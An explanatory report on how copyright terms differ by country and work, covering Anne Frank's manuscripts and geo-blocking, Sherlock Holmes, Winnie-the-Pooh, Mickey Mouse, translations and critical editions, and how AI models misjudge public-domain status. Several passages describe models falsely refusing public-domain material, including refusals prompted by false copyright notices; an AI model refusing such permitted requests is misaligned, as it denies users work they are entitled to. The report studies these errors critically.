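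"The Waste Land" needs a different calculation because Congress extended the copyright term too late to cover it. The poem's copyright expired at the end of 1997, after the maximum term then available of 75 years (28 years plus a 47-year renewal). When Congress added another 20 years on 27 October 1998, the poem had been in the public domain for almost ten months, and the extension applied only to copyrights that were still running, as the statute reprinted by the U.S. Copyright Office shows.

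A model that applies the 95-year rule to the poem will date its entry into the public domain to 2018. This doesn't affect someone who wants to quote the poem today, because it is in the public domain either way. But a tester who grades only the final answer will miss that the model got the rule wrong, and the same error could matter for a question about copyright status in an earlier year.

All of these dates are for the original English texts. A translation has a separate term.

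### Anne Frank's manuscripts

Sometimes a country keeps an old, longer copyright term for certain works after changing its general rule. Anne Frank's writings are an example, and they led to a ruling in July 2026 on what a publisher must do when a text is in the public domain in only some countries.

Anne Frank died in 1945, and her father published an edited version of her diary in 1947. Mondaq's *Blocking Copyright Risk*, a legal commentary on the case, reports that Dutch copyright in that version expired in 2016, which matches the rule of 70 years after the author's death, counted from the end of that year. Other parts of her manuscripts were first published in 1986 and stay under copyright in the Netherlands until 2037, because an older Dutch rule protected posthumous works for 50 years after publication, counted the same way. When EU countries moved to a common term in 1995, the EU let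 longer terms that were already running continue. Belgium has no such longer term for the manuscripts, so they are in the public domain there.

The Anne Frank Fonds, which Anne Frank's father founded, owns the copyright. The similarly named Anne Frank Stichting, which maintains the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam, worked with two scholarly bodies on an edition of the manuscripts in Dutch, which went online free in September 2021. The website blocked visitors from countries where the manuscripts were still under copyright. The Fonds sued anyway, because a Dutch reader could get round the block with a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be connecting from somewhere else.

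On 9 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-788/24, which the Dutch Supreme Court had referred to it. According to the CJEU's press release, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026), someone may put a work online free of charge in the EU countries where it is in the public domain, even if it is still protected in another, as long as they use an effective measure to keep out visitors from the countries where it is protected. State-of-the-art geo-blocking, which restricts access by location, can meet that requirement even if a VPN can defeat it.

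If the geoblock is not effective, the person who put the work online, not the VPN provider, is responsible for the resulting infringement. The CJEU did not decide the dispute, which goes back to the Dutch Supreme Court. Trimble (2026) points out in *CJEU Judgment on Geoblocking & Standards for Knowledge of Foreign Copyright Laws* that the national court also has to judge whether this website's geoblock was effective.

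Trimble describes a passenger at Amsterdam's airport who tried to open the edition and got a message that it was unavailable in the Netherlands for copyright reasons. She then connected through a server in Belgium and was asked to confirm that she was in one of the countries where the manuscripts are in the public domain. Falsely confirming this would presumably have given her access.

The judgment's standard of knowledge may be its most far-reaching part. Trimble quotes the CJEU as placing the duty to block on anyone who "knows or ought reasonably to have known" that a work is still protected in some EU countries. The publishers of the Anne Frank edition knew, since they had built the block. Trimble asks whether courts will expect as much from an occasional social media user as from a company, and warns that too strict a standard would make some lawful publishing too expensive.

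The case concerned a website that offers the same text to everyone it admits. The CJEU did not have to consider whether a chat assistant also communicates a work to the public when it sends a passage to the one person who asked for it. If a court decided that it does, a large company would probably struggle to argue that it could not have known when a well-known author such as Agatha Christie died.

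### Why one yes or no is not enough

An assistant that answers "yes, it's in the public domain" is assuming a particular country's law, even if it doesn't name the country. Often it has no good basis for that assumption, because a user who writes in English could be in Toronto, Auckland or Berlin. The company that runs the assistant can estimate a user's location from their internet address, as the Anne Frank website does, but the model can use this estimate only if the company passes it on.

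Copyright terms depend on where the work will be used, which may not be where the user is. A British publisher can print a new edition of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for sale in the UK but needs permission to sell it in the United States before 2045. Someone who wants to put the whole novel on an unrestricted website has to consider the law in every country where people can open it. Knowing that a user is in London is enough if they want to print a chapter for a local reading group, but not if they are planning an international e-book.

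The company has the same problem on a larger scale. If it gives every user the American answer, it will clear *The Murder at the Vicarage* for British users, who may not copy it. If it quotes only works that are in the public domain in every country, it will refuse that novel to Americans until at least 2047 and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to the British until 2045. This stricter policy avoids false clearance, but it applies foreign law to people who are not subject to it.

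The texts that models learn from may also bias them towards the American answer. Every December and January, articles list the works entering the public domain, and many of the English-language ones are about US law. The best-known list comes from a research centre at Duke University. Jenkins and Boyle (2025), in *January 1, 2026 is Public Domain Day*, state near the top that their page is "only about US law". But they don't name a country in the full title, where they write that works from 1930 "are open to all".

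News outlets and libraries also report which works are entering the US public domain. NPR's *The cultural works becoming public domain in 2026* (Treisman, 2025) specifies US law in the text but not in the headline. Emory University's *Works from 1930 enter the US public domain* names the country in its title and lists Agatha Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage* among the highlights. A British reader who remembers the list but forgets that it applies to the US will wrongly think Christie's novel is in the public domain in Britain.

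Some of the yearly coverage is about other countries. Loughborough University's *Public Domain Day 2026* explains the UK term and warns that a work can be free in one country and protected in another. Nobody seems to have counted how much of the coverage is American, so the claim that most of it is American is an impression from examples. A model trained on these articles may associate a title more strongly with "public domain in 2026" than with the country where that is true, but this is also untested.

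Documented cases of a model presenting one country's answer as universal are hard to find, and a limited search found no study that measured the mistake. Liu and colleagues came closest by testing models on books that are under copyright in only some countries, but they recorded whether the models supplied the text and did not ask about its legal status. A model that refuses to supply text from *The Grapes of Wrath* without asking where the user lives may be applying American law, or it may not be applying any country's law.

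The other evidence is anecdotal. In the posted conversation, Claude 3 Opus quoted *A Farewell to Arms* based only on the book's copyright status in the United States. It said that this status applied to the United States, but it did not ask where the user was.

A simple test would be to ask a model for the status of each of the three works in the table, first without naming a country and then for the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. If the model answers correctly for each named country but gives only the US status when none is named, it can apply the rules but is assuming that the user is in the US. If it gives the US status for every country, it has not learned the other rules or is not applying them.

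## Characters that leave copyright one story at a time

A request for a new story about an old character is harder to judge than a request for an old text. *A Tale of Two Cities* was published in 1859, and that date is enough to settle its copyright status. Sherlock Holmes, however, appears in sixty works that Arthur Conan Doyle published between 1887 and 1927, and in many films and novels by other people. Each work has its own copyright, and in the United States these copyrights expire one after another, so for years a writer may be free to use some parts of a character but not others.

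### What an expired story sets free

Once the US copyright in a story expires, anyone may use its characters as they appear in that story, as Jenkins and Boyle explain in *Public Domain Day 2025*. If a character returns in a later story still under copyright, that copyright covers only what the later story adds. The later story is legally a derivative work, even if the same author wrote both.

The addition must also be original creative expression. General ideas, trivial changes and stock elements that any story of its kind would contain don't count.

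Some characters are too thin to have a copyright. In 1930, an American judge found that two lovers in a play were so faintly drawn that anyone could put similar lovers in a new play. In 1954, an appeals court went further and held that Sam Spade, the detective in *The Maltese Falcon*, had never been protected separately from the novel. Later courts have been less strict and accepted Mickey Mouse and even the Batmobile as copyrightable characters.

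To apply these rules, a model has to break the request into features, then determine which work each feature first appeared in and whether that work is still under copyright. If it is, the model also has to determine whether copyright covers that kind of feature.

A character's features don't always enter the public domain in the order in which they appeared. Popeye first appeared in 1929, and a 1931 strip attributed his strength to spinach. Jenkins and Boyle searched the US copyright records and found no renewal for the 1931 strip. If they are right, the spinach has been in the public domain for decades, while Popeye himself entered it only on 1 January 2025.

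### Sherlock Holmes and the last ten stories

The best-known ruling on characters in a series came from a dispute over an anthology. Leslie Klinger, a lawyer and Holmes scholar, co-edited *A Study in Sherlock* (2011), which contained new stories by modern authors. Conan Doyle's estate told the publisher, Random House, that it needed a licence, and Random House paid $5,000 for one. When Klinger and his co-editor planned a sequel, the estate warned the new publisher, Pegasus Books, not to expect Amazon and other large retailers to sell an unlicensed book. Pegasus refused to go ahead without a licence, and Klinger sued the estate.

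By then, the US copyrights in fifty of the sixty works had expired. The last ten stories, published from 1923 to 1927, were still protected. Klinger asked the court to declare that he could use material from the fifty, and accepted that he could not use original material found only in the ten.

The estate argued that Holmes and Watson could not be divided in this way. It distinguished "flat" characters, whom an author describes completely when they first appear, from "round" ones, who develop. Doyle kept developing Holmes and Watson until his last story, so the estate considered them incomplete until then. It concluded that nobody should be able to copy even the early versions without a licence until the last copyright expired at the end of 2022.

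The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled for Klinger in June 2014. Writing for the court in *Leslie Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd*, Judge Posner (2014) found no basis in statute or case law for extending a copyright past its expiry because the author had later changed the character. He relied on an earlier case about the radio characters Amos and Andy, whose first scripts had entered the public domain while later ones were still protected. The later copyrights covered only what the later scripts had added. Likewise, the copyrights on the ten late Holmes stories covered only what those stories added, such as Holmes's new liking for dogs and Watson's second marriage.

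The estate also claimed that copyright could not, in practice, protect those additions without protecting the completed characters. Posner answered that this would be true only if nobody could tell the early Holmes from the late one, in which case the late stories would have added nothing original to protect. He also doubted that a character becomes complete in the order of publication. "The Adventure of the Veiled Lodger" came out in 1927 but is set in 1896, so a late story can add details about a younger Holmes.

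The estate's argument about incentives was more reasonable. If an author loses the copyright in an early version of a character, other writers can compete with the author's own later versions, and the author has less reason to improve the character. Posner accepted that this might weaken an author's incentive, but not Doyle's, since he had been dead for 84 years. Posner also thought that longer protection would discourage other writers, who would need more licences, and would tempt authors to keep reviving old characters instead of inventing new ones. The estate was in effect asking for 135 years of protection for Holmes as he appeared in 1887.

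The judgment binds federal courts in only three Midwestern states, but Posner drew on decisions from two other appeals courts, so the rule has support elsewhere. The ruling is still narrow. The court decided that Klinger could copy Holmes and Watson as they appear in the early stories. It did not decide whether his finished book would take anything from the ten late stories, because the judges could not have known that without reading it.

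Klinger then asked for his legal fees, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit awarded them in August 2014 in a second opinion, *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate, Ltd* (2014). Jenkins and Boyle quote Posner's description of the estate's licensing demands as "a form of extortion". The estate had asked for licence fees low enough that most publishers would rather pay than go to court. Those payments left a long public record of licensed Holmes books and films, which makes it look as if a licence was necessary.

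### The Enola Holmes dispute

In June 2020, the estate itself sued, with a narrower claim. Nancy Springer had written six novels about Enola Holmes, the detective's younger sister, and Netflix was about to release a film based on them. The Conan Doyle Estate's *Complaint for Injunction and Damages* (2020) conceded that anyone could use Holmes as Doyle had developed him in the public-domain stories. But it argued that Doyle, who had lost a son and a brother, returned to Holmes after the First World War and gave him new qualities. The Holmes of these later stories could express emotion, be a real friend to Watson and respect women, and the estate said that Springer had copied this version.

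The estate's main example was "The Three Garridebs" (1924). The villain shoots Watson, who sees from Holmes's alarm that his friend has "a great heart" as well as "a great brain". In one of Springer's novels, Watson goes missing and Holmes can barely control his voice as he talks to Watson's wife. The estate said that Holmes never shows such concern for Watson in the earlier stories.

The complaint lists the publication years of the ten late stories, and the publication-plus-95 rule gives the dates on which they became free.

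| Published | Number of stories | In the US public domain from |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 1 | 1 January 2019 |
| 1924 | 3 | 1 January 2020 |
| 1926 | 4 | 1 January 2022 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1 January 2023 |

When the estate sued, "The Three Garridebs" had therefore been in the public domain for almost six months. The estate could still try to sue over earlier copying, because US law allows three years to bring an infringement claim. But anyone who started a new Holmes story that June could freely use the scene and the rest of "The Three Garridebs".

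The parties settled and agreed to dismiss the case in December 2020, so no court decided whether the warmer Holmes was protected. Jenkins writes in *Public Domain Day 2023* that the estate's theory did not succeed, and argues that warmth, respect and an interest in dogs are generic traits, which copyright does not cover.

That seems right for warmth, since a writer hardly needs Doyle's permission to make a cold character kinder. It is less clear for Holmes's change of heart about dogs. Posner had assumed in 2014 that this was original enough to be protected, but he didn't have to decide because Klinger didn't want to use it. Until the end of 2022, an assistant therefore had some reason to keep the more specific late details out of a new story for an American user, though it never had a good reason to make Holmes unfeeling.

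The question stopped mattering in practice in the United States on 1 January 2023, when the last two Sherlock Holmes stories entered the public domain. In the UK, the whole series has been in the public domain since at least 2001, because Doyle died in 1930.

### Winnie-the-Pooh has two clocks

A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh* (1926) entered the US public domain on 1 January 2022, as Jenkins records in *Public Domain Day 2022*. Tigger first appears in *The House at Pooh Corner* (1928), which entered the public domain in 2024. The University of Notre Dame's Hesburgh Libraries (2024) included that book among the year's highlights. In 2022 and 2023, an American could publish a new story about Pooh and Piglet but could not add Milne's Tigger without permission.

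In countries where copyright runs for a set number of years after the author's death, the text of both books enters the public domain at the same time, but the illustrations may follow later. Milne died in 1956, and E. H. Shepard, who drew the illustrations, died in 1976. The table gives the year in which each part enters the public domain, always on 1 January.

| Country | *Winnie-the-Pooh*, text | *The House at Pooh Corner*, text | Shepard's drawings in the two books |
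|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 | 2024 | 2022 and 2024 |
| United Kingdom | 2027 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Canada | 2007 | 2007 | 2047 |
| New Zealand | 2007 | 2007 | 2027 |

The British dates are typical of countries with the life-plus-70 rule. Milne died in 1956 and Shepard in 1976, so the text becomes free on 1 January 2027 and the drawings on 1 January 2047. Canada's longer term did not restore copyright in Milne's text, as York University points out in a discussion of Pooh. It did extend copyright in Shepard's drawings, which would otherwise have become free there on 1 January 2027. They should become free on that date in New Zealand, which still has a life-plus-50 term.

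As of December 2026, a British publisher has a few weeks to wait before Milne's text is free to use, and another twenty years for Shepard's drawings. An assistant that answers "Pooh is free in the UK" in January will be wrong if the user wants to reproduce one of the drawings, though right if they want to reprint a chapter.

The best-known picture of Pooh, in a red shirt, comes from neither man's books. Plagiarism Today's *What Winnie-the-Pooh Lapsing into the Public Domain Really Means* (2022) dates its first publication to 1932. The law firm Norris McLaughlin, in *What's New in the Public Domain and What it Means for You*, says the coloured version was created in 1931. Both could be right if the picture was published a year after it was created. The US term runs from publication, so a picture published in 1931 would enter the public domain on 1 January 2027, and one published in 1932 a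 year later, assuming the owner renewed the copyright.

A plain red shirt may be too trivial an addition for copyright to protect on its own. A reader who commented on IPWatchdog's *How ‘Public’ is the Public Domain* (2022) recalled that Pooh wears a shirt in a wintry chapter of the 1926 book, although the illustration doesn't show its colour. A model would be safer avoiding copying the coloured Pooh as a whole than treating the shirt as a legal test.

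Disney's first Pooh film came out in 1966, and its images, dialogue and songs are under copyright in the United States until the end of 2061. People who adapted the 1926 book have generally avoided them. According to IPWatchdog, the actor Ryan Reynolds used the style of the original illustrations in a mobile phone advertisement, and the cartoonist Luke McGarry drew a shirtless Pooh in his own style. Both kept the hyphens in "Winnie-the-Pooh", which Disney leaves out. The hyphens can't matter much for copyright, since names are not copyrightable, but they may help show that Disney didn't make the work.

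The makers of the Pooh horror film were also careful to avoid visuals similar to anything still under copyright, according to Rebecca Tushnet, interviewed in Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law I.P. expert explains how Disney has influenced U.S. copyright law*. In her view, anyone may make new works as long as they use only the public-domain elements.

### Mickey Mouse since 2024

On 1 January 2024, Mickey and Minnie entered the US public domain as they appear in the 1928 cartoons *Steamboat Willie* and *Plane Crazy*, along with everything else original to the two films. Writers can also put the characters in new stories. Nguyen (2024), in *Why the earliest version of Mickey Mouse is entering the public domain*, quotes Jenkins's suggestion that Mickey could pilot a spaceship instead of standing at a steering wheel.

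More of Mickey has become free each year since.

| Version | What it adds | In the US public domain from |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 cartoons | Mickey and Minnie, before the gloves and before Mickey's first words | 1 January 2024 |
| 1929 cartoons | White gloves and speech | 1 January 2025 |
| 1930 cartoons and first week of comic strips | Pluto, first named Rover | 1 January 2026 |
| 1939 redesign | A face closer to the modern one | 1 January 2035 |

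Jenkins and Boyle count nine Mickey cartoons among the works from 1930, as does Axios' *Betty Boop, Mickey Mouse works enter the public domain in 2026* (2025). The last date in the table is calculated from the redesign year given by Smithsonian Magazine, which adds that courts may have to decide exactly which details of the later Mickeys are protected.

Articles from January 2024 often warn against giving Mickey Mouse gloves. That advice was sensible for one year, until the gloves entered the US public domain in January 2025. A model that still gives the warning to an American in December 2026 is nearly two years out of date, though it would be right to advise against using Mickey's 1939 face, which is still under copyright.

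### What trademark law does and doesn't restrict

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies who made a product, and trademark law stops other sellers from using it in a way that misleads buyers. For example, Nike can stop a rival from putting the Nike swoosh on running shoes.

Trademarks have no fixed term. The Harvard law professor Ruth Okediji told Michigan Public (2024) that an owner keeps protection as long as the mark remains distinctive for its goods and services. Disney therefore still has trademark rights in Mickey's name and image, although the copyright in the 1928 cartoons has expired.

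Trademark rights are much narrower than a copyright. Santa Clara University's *The Courthouse of Mouse* explains that a film-maker may use the 1928 Mickey but may not falsely suggest that Disney produced, sponsored or approved the film. They are also tied to particular kinds of product. Jenkins and Boyle point out that Popeyes chicken can coexist with the trademark for Popeye the sailor because the products are unrelated.

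They list several protections for people who make new creative works. A writer may use a trademarked name to refer accurately to the character. A title may include a trademark if it has some artistic relevance to the work and does not explicitly mislead people about who made it. The US Supreme Court has also warned against using trademark law to create "a species of mutant copyright law". Clearly naming the author and including a disclaimer help prevent confusion, but neither is required.

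In practice, the boundary is still contested. Hackaday's *Steamboat Willie Still Tests Copyright* (2025) reported in September that a law firm had asked a judge to protect it from trademark claims over its use of the 1928 character. The Conan Doyle estate also made trademark claims in its Enola Holmes complaint. It listed registrations of "Sherlock Holmes" for goods including clothing and electronic gaming machines, and argued that the title *Enola Holmes* would make people think the estate had approved the books and the film. The settlement left that claim undecided as well.

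For an assistant, the purpose of a request matters more than the character's name. A story about Mickey written for someone to read does not sell anything under Disney's brand, but a Mickey logo for a new line of children's clothes might well mislead buyers, even if the drawing copies nothing made after 1928.

### Three requests

A limited search found no published test of how assistants or image generators handle characters that are free in some versions and protected in others. The mistakes suggested below are therefore inferred, partly from 2024 tests of whole texts. In one, Liu and colleagues found that a false copyright notice could make three models refuse most or all requests for public-domain books. A user who repeats an estate's old claim about a character might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

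Suppose a user asks for a new Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective comforts a wounded Watson. In December 2026, the model can write it for a user in the United States or the UK, drawing on all sixty of Doyle's works. If the model replies that it needs the estate's permission, it is treating the whole character as protected, perhaps because it has learned from the many reports of licences and lawsuits. A model might also write the story but keep Holmes cold, a precaution that became unnecessary when the last copyrights expired.

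The opposite error would be to assume that everything called Sherlock Holmes is in the public domain. Nancy Springer created Enola Holmes, and the first novel about her came out only in 2006. Modern television versions have their own dialogue, plots and characters. If a user asks for a "Sherlock" story and mentions smartphones, the model can put Doyle's detective in the present day, but it should not reproduce scenes from a particular series. The estate's trademarks are no reason to leave Holmes's name out of the story.

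Whether someone can publish a Pooh story with Tigger without a license depends on the country. This has been allowed in Canada since 2007 and in the US since 1 January 2024. In the UK, Milne's text is still under copyright until the end of December 2026, so a model should advise waiting until January to publish there. If a model refuses an American's request because "Tigger is still protected", its answer is out of date, as that was last true in 2023. A model can also wrongly apply the US date elsewhere, for example by telling a British user in December 2026 that Pooh has been free since 2022.

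Even when Tigger is out of copyright, a model asked for a typical Tigger scene could include a Disney song or a line from a film by mistake. Most people know him from Disney, and the model's training data probably contains far more about the films than about Milne's chapters. If the user also wants illustrations, an answer for Britain has to explain that the new story will be free to publish in January but Shepard's drawings will not be free to copy until 2047.

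The request for a description of Mickey at the wheel of a steamboat is the easiest of the three for an American user. The scene comes from a film in the public domain, so the model can describe it in any amount of detail. Declining on the grounds that Disney owns Mickey would be a false refusal. Mickey is a trademark, but that doesn't justify refusing, because a description of an old cartoon doesn't suggest that Disney is selling or endorsing anything.

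The same words are harder for an image generator to handle, because it may well have learned "Mickey Mouse" mainly from modern pictures. It could draw the post-1939 face above the 1928 steering wheel, giving the user a protected design in a public-domain scene. Asking for "the 1928 version" might help, but someone would still have to compare the result with the film, feature by feature. White gloves alone would not be a problem in the United States, where they have been in the public domain since 2025.

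## Translations, new editions and manuscripts of old texts

A title such as the *Odyssey* can refer to a Greek poem, to any of dozens of translations, or to a printed edition with an introduction, notes and maps. Each contribution has its own author and copyright term, just as Shepard's drawings stay under copyright in the UK after Milne's text enters the public domain. An assistant asked for "the *Odyssey*" has to choose one of these texts, and the wrong choice can lead to a wrong answer about copyright.

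The IPKat, a blog on intellectual property law, points out that the Berne Convention requires countries to protect a sufficiently original translation as a work in its own right. The translator's copyright covers only what the translator contributed and doesn't affect the status of the original. Under the same principle, the blog notes, anyone may use Perrault's Puss in Boots but not the cat from *Shrek*.

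### The *Odyssey* in Greek and English

Homer's Greek has never been under copyright. Samuel Butler published an English prose translation in 1900 and died in 1902, so his version is in the public domain under both the publication-plus-95 and life-plus-70 rules. Emily Wilson published her verse translation in 2017. She is still alive, so a life-plus-70 term cannot expire before the end of 2096.

If a model treats any version of the *Odyssey* as free to quote because Homer died thousands of years ago, it will be right about the Greek text and, by coincidence, about Butler's translation, but wrong about Wilson's, which is protected by copyright. A model that refuses to quote the *Odyssey* in English because modern translations are copyrighted will wrongly refuse to quote Butler's.

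Readers can tell Butler's translation of the Odyssey from Wilson's fairly easily. Butler uses Roman names, such as Ulysses for Odysseus and Minerva for Athena, while Wilson's first line is "Tell me about a complicated man." Many other translations of Homer are more alike than these two.

### A German war novel and its translations

Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* is harder to judge, because the original and its best-known translation are both recent enough that their publication dates matter. According to *Try Simply to Tell*, an essay on the novel's textual history, a Berlin newspaper began serialising the German text on 10 November 1928, and the book followed in January 1929. A London publisher brought out Arthur Wesley Wheen's English translation that March.

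Project Gutenberg's e-book of the translation, *All quiet on the Western Front* (Remarque, 2025), lists the author's death in 1970 and that of the translator, Wheen, in 1971. AustLit, a database of Australian literature, gives the exact date of Wheen's death as 15 March 1971. The table shows when each text became or will become free of copyright, always on 1 January.

| Text | United States | UK and most of the EU | Canada |
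|---|---|---|---|
| Remarque's German | 2024 (1928 + 96) | 2041 (1970 + 71) | 2021 (1970 + 51) |
| Wheen's English | 2025 (1929 + 96) | 2042 (1971 + 71) | 2022 (1971 + 51) |

The American dates match the yearly lists. Emory University's *Works from 1928 enter the US public domain* includes the novel "in the original German" among the books that entered the public domain in 2024, and Jenkins and Boyle list Wheen's translation a year later. Project Gutenberg released its e-book of the translation on 1 January 2025, the first day it could, labelled "Public domain in the USA".

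A reader in London can't rely on that label. Wheen's translation also contains Remarque's story and characters, so anyone who wants to reprint it in the UK has to wait for both copyrights to expire. During 2041, a British publisher will be able to commission a new translation from the German but not reprint Wheen's. The rule of the shorter term doesn't bring the European expiry dates forward, even though Remarque later became an American citizen, because the novel first came out in Germany.

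In Canada, Wheen's translation became free in the last year before the longer term took effect.

The expiry of the German original's US copyright in 2024 has also added to the number of protected texts, because translators no longer need permission to publish new versions there. Open Letters Review's *All Quiet on the Western Front by Erich Maria Remarque* discusses Kurt Beals's 2025 translation and predicts a few more. Military Times' *All Quiet on the Western Front finds a new voice* (2026) reports a later one by the Harvard scholar Maria Tatar. Brian Murdoch's 1993 translation was sold only in the UK. All four translators use the same English title, but as of December 2026 only Wheen's version is in the American public domain.

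Even "Wheen's translation" can mean several texts. His American publisher, Little, Brown, made cuts because it feared Boston's obscenity laws, and the Book-of-the-Month Club asked for more. According to the essay on the novel's history, a Boston printing of January 1930 lacks two long passages that are in the London text, an 806-word scene at an open-air latrine and a four-page scene in which a soldier's wife visits him in hospital. Five shorter cuts removed, among other things, two jokes about farting. A version that restored the missing passages came out later in 1930.

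American printings of the translation carry four copyright dates: 1929, 1930, 1957 and 1958. The last two are renewal dates. A model that mistook 1958 for the publication year and added 95 years would calculate that the book's copyright lasts until the end of 2053, although the 1929 and 1930 texts are now in the public domain in the United States.

Lists of works entering the public domain sometimes distinguish an original from its translations, but a model can easily miss the distinction. Jenkins and Boyle's list for 2025 includes Rainer Maria Rilke's *Letters to a Young Poet* with a note that only the German version is meant. A model that learned the title and year but not the note would treat English translations as public domain, even though they may still be under copyright.

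### What a new edition adds

In the United States, what a publisher can protect in a new edition of an old book depends on whether it added anything original. The leading case is *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), in which Rural sued Feist for copying more than a thousand listings from Rural's telephone directory into a larger one. The Supreme Court held that Rural had no copyright in names and numbers arranged alphabetically. To be protected, a work has to originate with its author and show at least a little creativity, and the labour of compiling it doesn't count.

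Under that test, a publisher who re-typesets *Pride and Prejudice* and corrects the misprints gets no copyright in Austen's text, however long the proofreading took. A new preface, explanatory notes or illustrations can have their own copyright because they are original work. An abridgement may also qualify if the editor's choices about what to keep show some creativity.

If a user asks for the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* "from the 2003 paperback", the model can supply Austen's text but should be careful with the editor's notes, which may still be under copyright. The UK also protects the typographical arrangement of a published edition, meaning the layout of its pages, for 25 years. That right restricts photocopying and scanning the pages, but not typing out the words.

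### Reconstructed texts in the EU

An editor working from a damaged or unclear manuscript has to decide what the author meant to write, and the resulting text is partly the editor's work. The CJEU ruled on a critical edition of this kind on 19 March 2026, in case C-649/23.

The underlying work was a Latin history of the Ottoman court, which Prince Dimitrie Cantemir wrote in the early eighteenth century. Its manuscript was found at Harvard in 1984. The Romanian professor Dan Slușanschi reconstructed the text and published it in 2001, with notes explaining his corrections and additions. In 2015, two years after his death, a Romanian foundation printed a Latin and Romanian edition that reproduced his whole text, including unpublished corrections. The edition mentioned him only in footnotes, and his heirs sued.

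According to *Originality in Thin Spaces* (Diaconiță, 2026), the foundation and the institute that had supplied the text argued in their defence that Latin has strict rules and that an editor's only aim is to find the wording closest to the original author's intention. They said this left Slușanschi no room to express himself.

The CJEU disagreed in principle, holding that a critical edition can have copyright if the editor made free and creative choices, but not if technical rules determined the result. The Romanian court has to decide which is true of Slușanschi's edition. If the edition is protected, it gets the same level of protection as any other work. The copyright would cover only his contribution, and Cantemir's text would stay in the public domain.

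Commentators disagree on how far this extends to the text itself. Diaconiță thinks an editor's choice of one Latin word over another can count as creative, even when guided by expertise, if the editor had real alternatives. The IPKat's writer thinks the originality probably lies in the structure of the edition and its notes, and doubts that someone trying to get as close as possible to another author's missing words is expressing their own personality.

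The IPKat's doubt seems reasonable for a single restored word, but less so for a long gap that different scholars would fill differently. If Diaconiță is right, even a Latin text without notes may contain phrases under copyright, and a reader or a model could not recognise them without comparing the edition with the manuscript.

Other courts had already faced similar claims. Wolters Kluwer's *Reconstructing the Author, Not Re-Privatising the Text* describes two of these cases. A British court protected modern performing editions of Lalande's baroque music, and an Israeli court protected a reconstruction of a Dead Sea Scrolls text, though the ancient fragments stayed free of copyright. Neither court applied the CJEU's test of free and creative choices. The commentary also warns that an authoritative edition can limit access in practice, even when the underlying work is in the public domain.

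EU law already gave such editions a weaker form of protection. The directive on copyright terms (*Duration of authors' rights*, 2006) lets member states protect critical and scientific publications of public-domain works for up to 30 years. Germany grants 25.

Clarke-Williams (2026), in *EU court copyright ruling raises questions over critical works protection*, reports that the judgment could undermine this existing law. It could do so because editors who qualify for full copyright have little use for a 30-year right. In Slușanschi's 2001 edition, for example, a 30-year right would run out at the end of 2031, while full copyright would last until the end of 2083, 70 years after his death.

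### Manuscripts that come out late

An old author's unpublished work can become protected, or stay protected, long after the author's other works have entered the public domain. Under the same EU directive, whoever first lawfully publishes a previously unpublished work after its copyright has expired gets rights equivalent to the author's economic rights for 25 years. If a German library found an unknown story by Dickens and published it in 2026, the library, not Dickens's descendants, could control copying in Germany until the end of 2051.

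The United States has no such right for publishers, but an old manuscript that the copyright owner first published between 1978 and 2002 generally stays under copyright there until the end of 2047, no matter when its author died. Louisa May Alcott died in 1888, and *Little Women* has long been in the public domain. Her novel *A Long Fatal Love Chase* wasn't published until 1995, so an American publisher can't treat it as free to use. A model that relies only on Alcott's dates would wrongly classify it as public domain.

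In the UK, many texts that were still unpublished in August 1989, and whose authors had died by then, remain under copyright until the end of 2039, even if they are centuries old.

### The King James Bible

The King James Bible was published in 1611, and anyone may copy it freely in the United States and almost everywhere else. In the UK, the Crown controls who may print it. This right comes from the royal prerogative rather than ordinary copyright law, and it does not expire. Cambridge University Press holds the patent for England as the King's Printer, and Scotland has a separate licensing system.

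A model that applies only the publication-plus-95 or life-plus-70 rule would miss this exception, which concerns printing the Bible in Britain. A British publisher planning a printed edition needs to know about it, but it is a poor reason to refuse someone who asks for a psalm, since the right concerns printing and British writers quote the translation all the time. No court seems to have considered whether the right could apply to a chatbot.

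A more likely problem is that the model supplies the wrong version of the Bible. The New King James Version, a revision published in full in 1982, is under copyright. It keeps much of the older phrasing but replaces words such as "thou" and "thy", so a model asked for the King James text "in slightly more modern English" could well reproduce it.

### False copyright notices

Publishers often print a new copyright notice and "all rights reserved" in reprints of public domain texts. Sometimes the notice is accurate but vague, because it covers only a new introduction and the publisher doesn't say that the rest is in the public domain. In other cases the publisher has added nothing and the claim is false.

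The law does little to discourage this. In the United States, knowingly placing a false copyright notice with fraudulent intent is a crime, but the maximum fine is $2,500. Only the government can enforce that provision, so a reader who loses time or money because of the notice can't sue under it.

Copyright notices in new editions could mislead a model more than a human reader. A digitised paperback of *Pride and Prejudice* may begin with a recent date, a company's name and a ban on copying. If the training data contains many such files, the model may associate the novel with a copyright claim, even though it has also learned when Austen lived.

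This could plausibly explain some false refusals, but nobody seems to have tested it. Developers could train two small models on the same novels, one with the notices and one without, and compare their refusals.

### When a model doesn't know whose translation it is quoting

A model reciting from memory can't check a title page for the translator's name, as a person copying from a book can. It may reproduce a passage of Homer that appeared in its training data in an essay or on a quotation website, without the translator's name. The model can then judge the copyright status of Homer's original correctly and still have no basis for judging that of the English translation.

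If a user asks for Butler's version of a scene from the *Odyssey*, a model may correctly identify his translation as being in the public domain but supply a passage from Wilson's translation under Butler's name. A user who reprints the passage may infringe Wilson's copyright, yet a tester who graded only the statement about copyright status would give the answer full marks.

The model could also mix translations, starting with Butler's sentences and continuing with someone else's. Changing a few words doesn't necessarily make a protected text free to use. Mueller and colleagues explain that under German law, an altered text can still count as a reproduction if it keeps the original's distinctive character and makes the same overall impression. Even a short extract can infringe if it is original enough to be protected.

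*OWL* (2025) tested how well models had memorised world literature in different languages. One task was to identify a book from a passage, and another was to fill in a character's name that had been removed. Models did well on famous titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, but accuracy could be close to zero for less prominent books and for translations the models had not seen. Neither task tested whether a model could identify a passage's translator.

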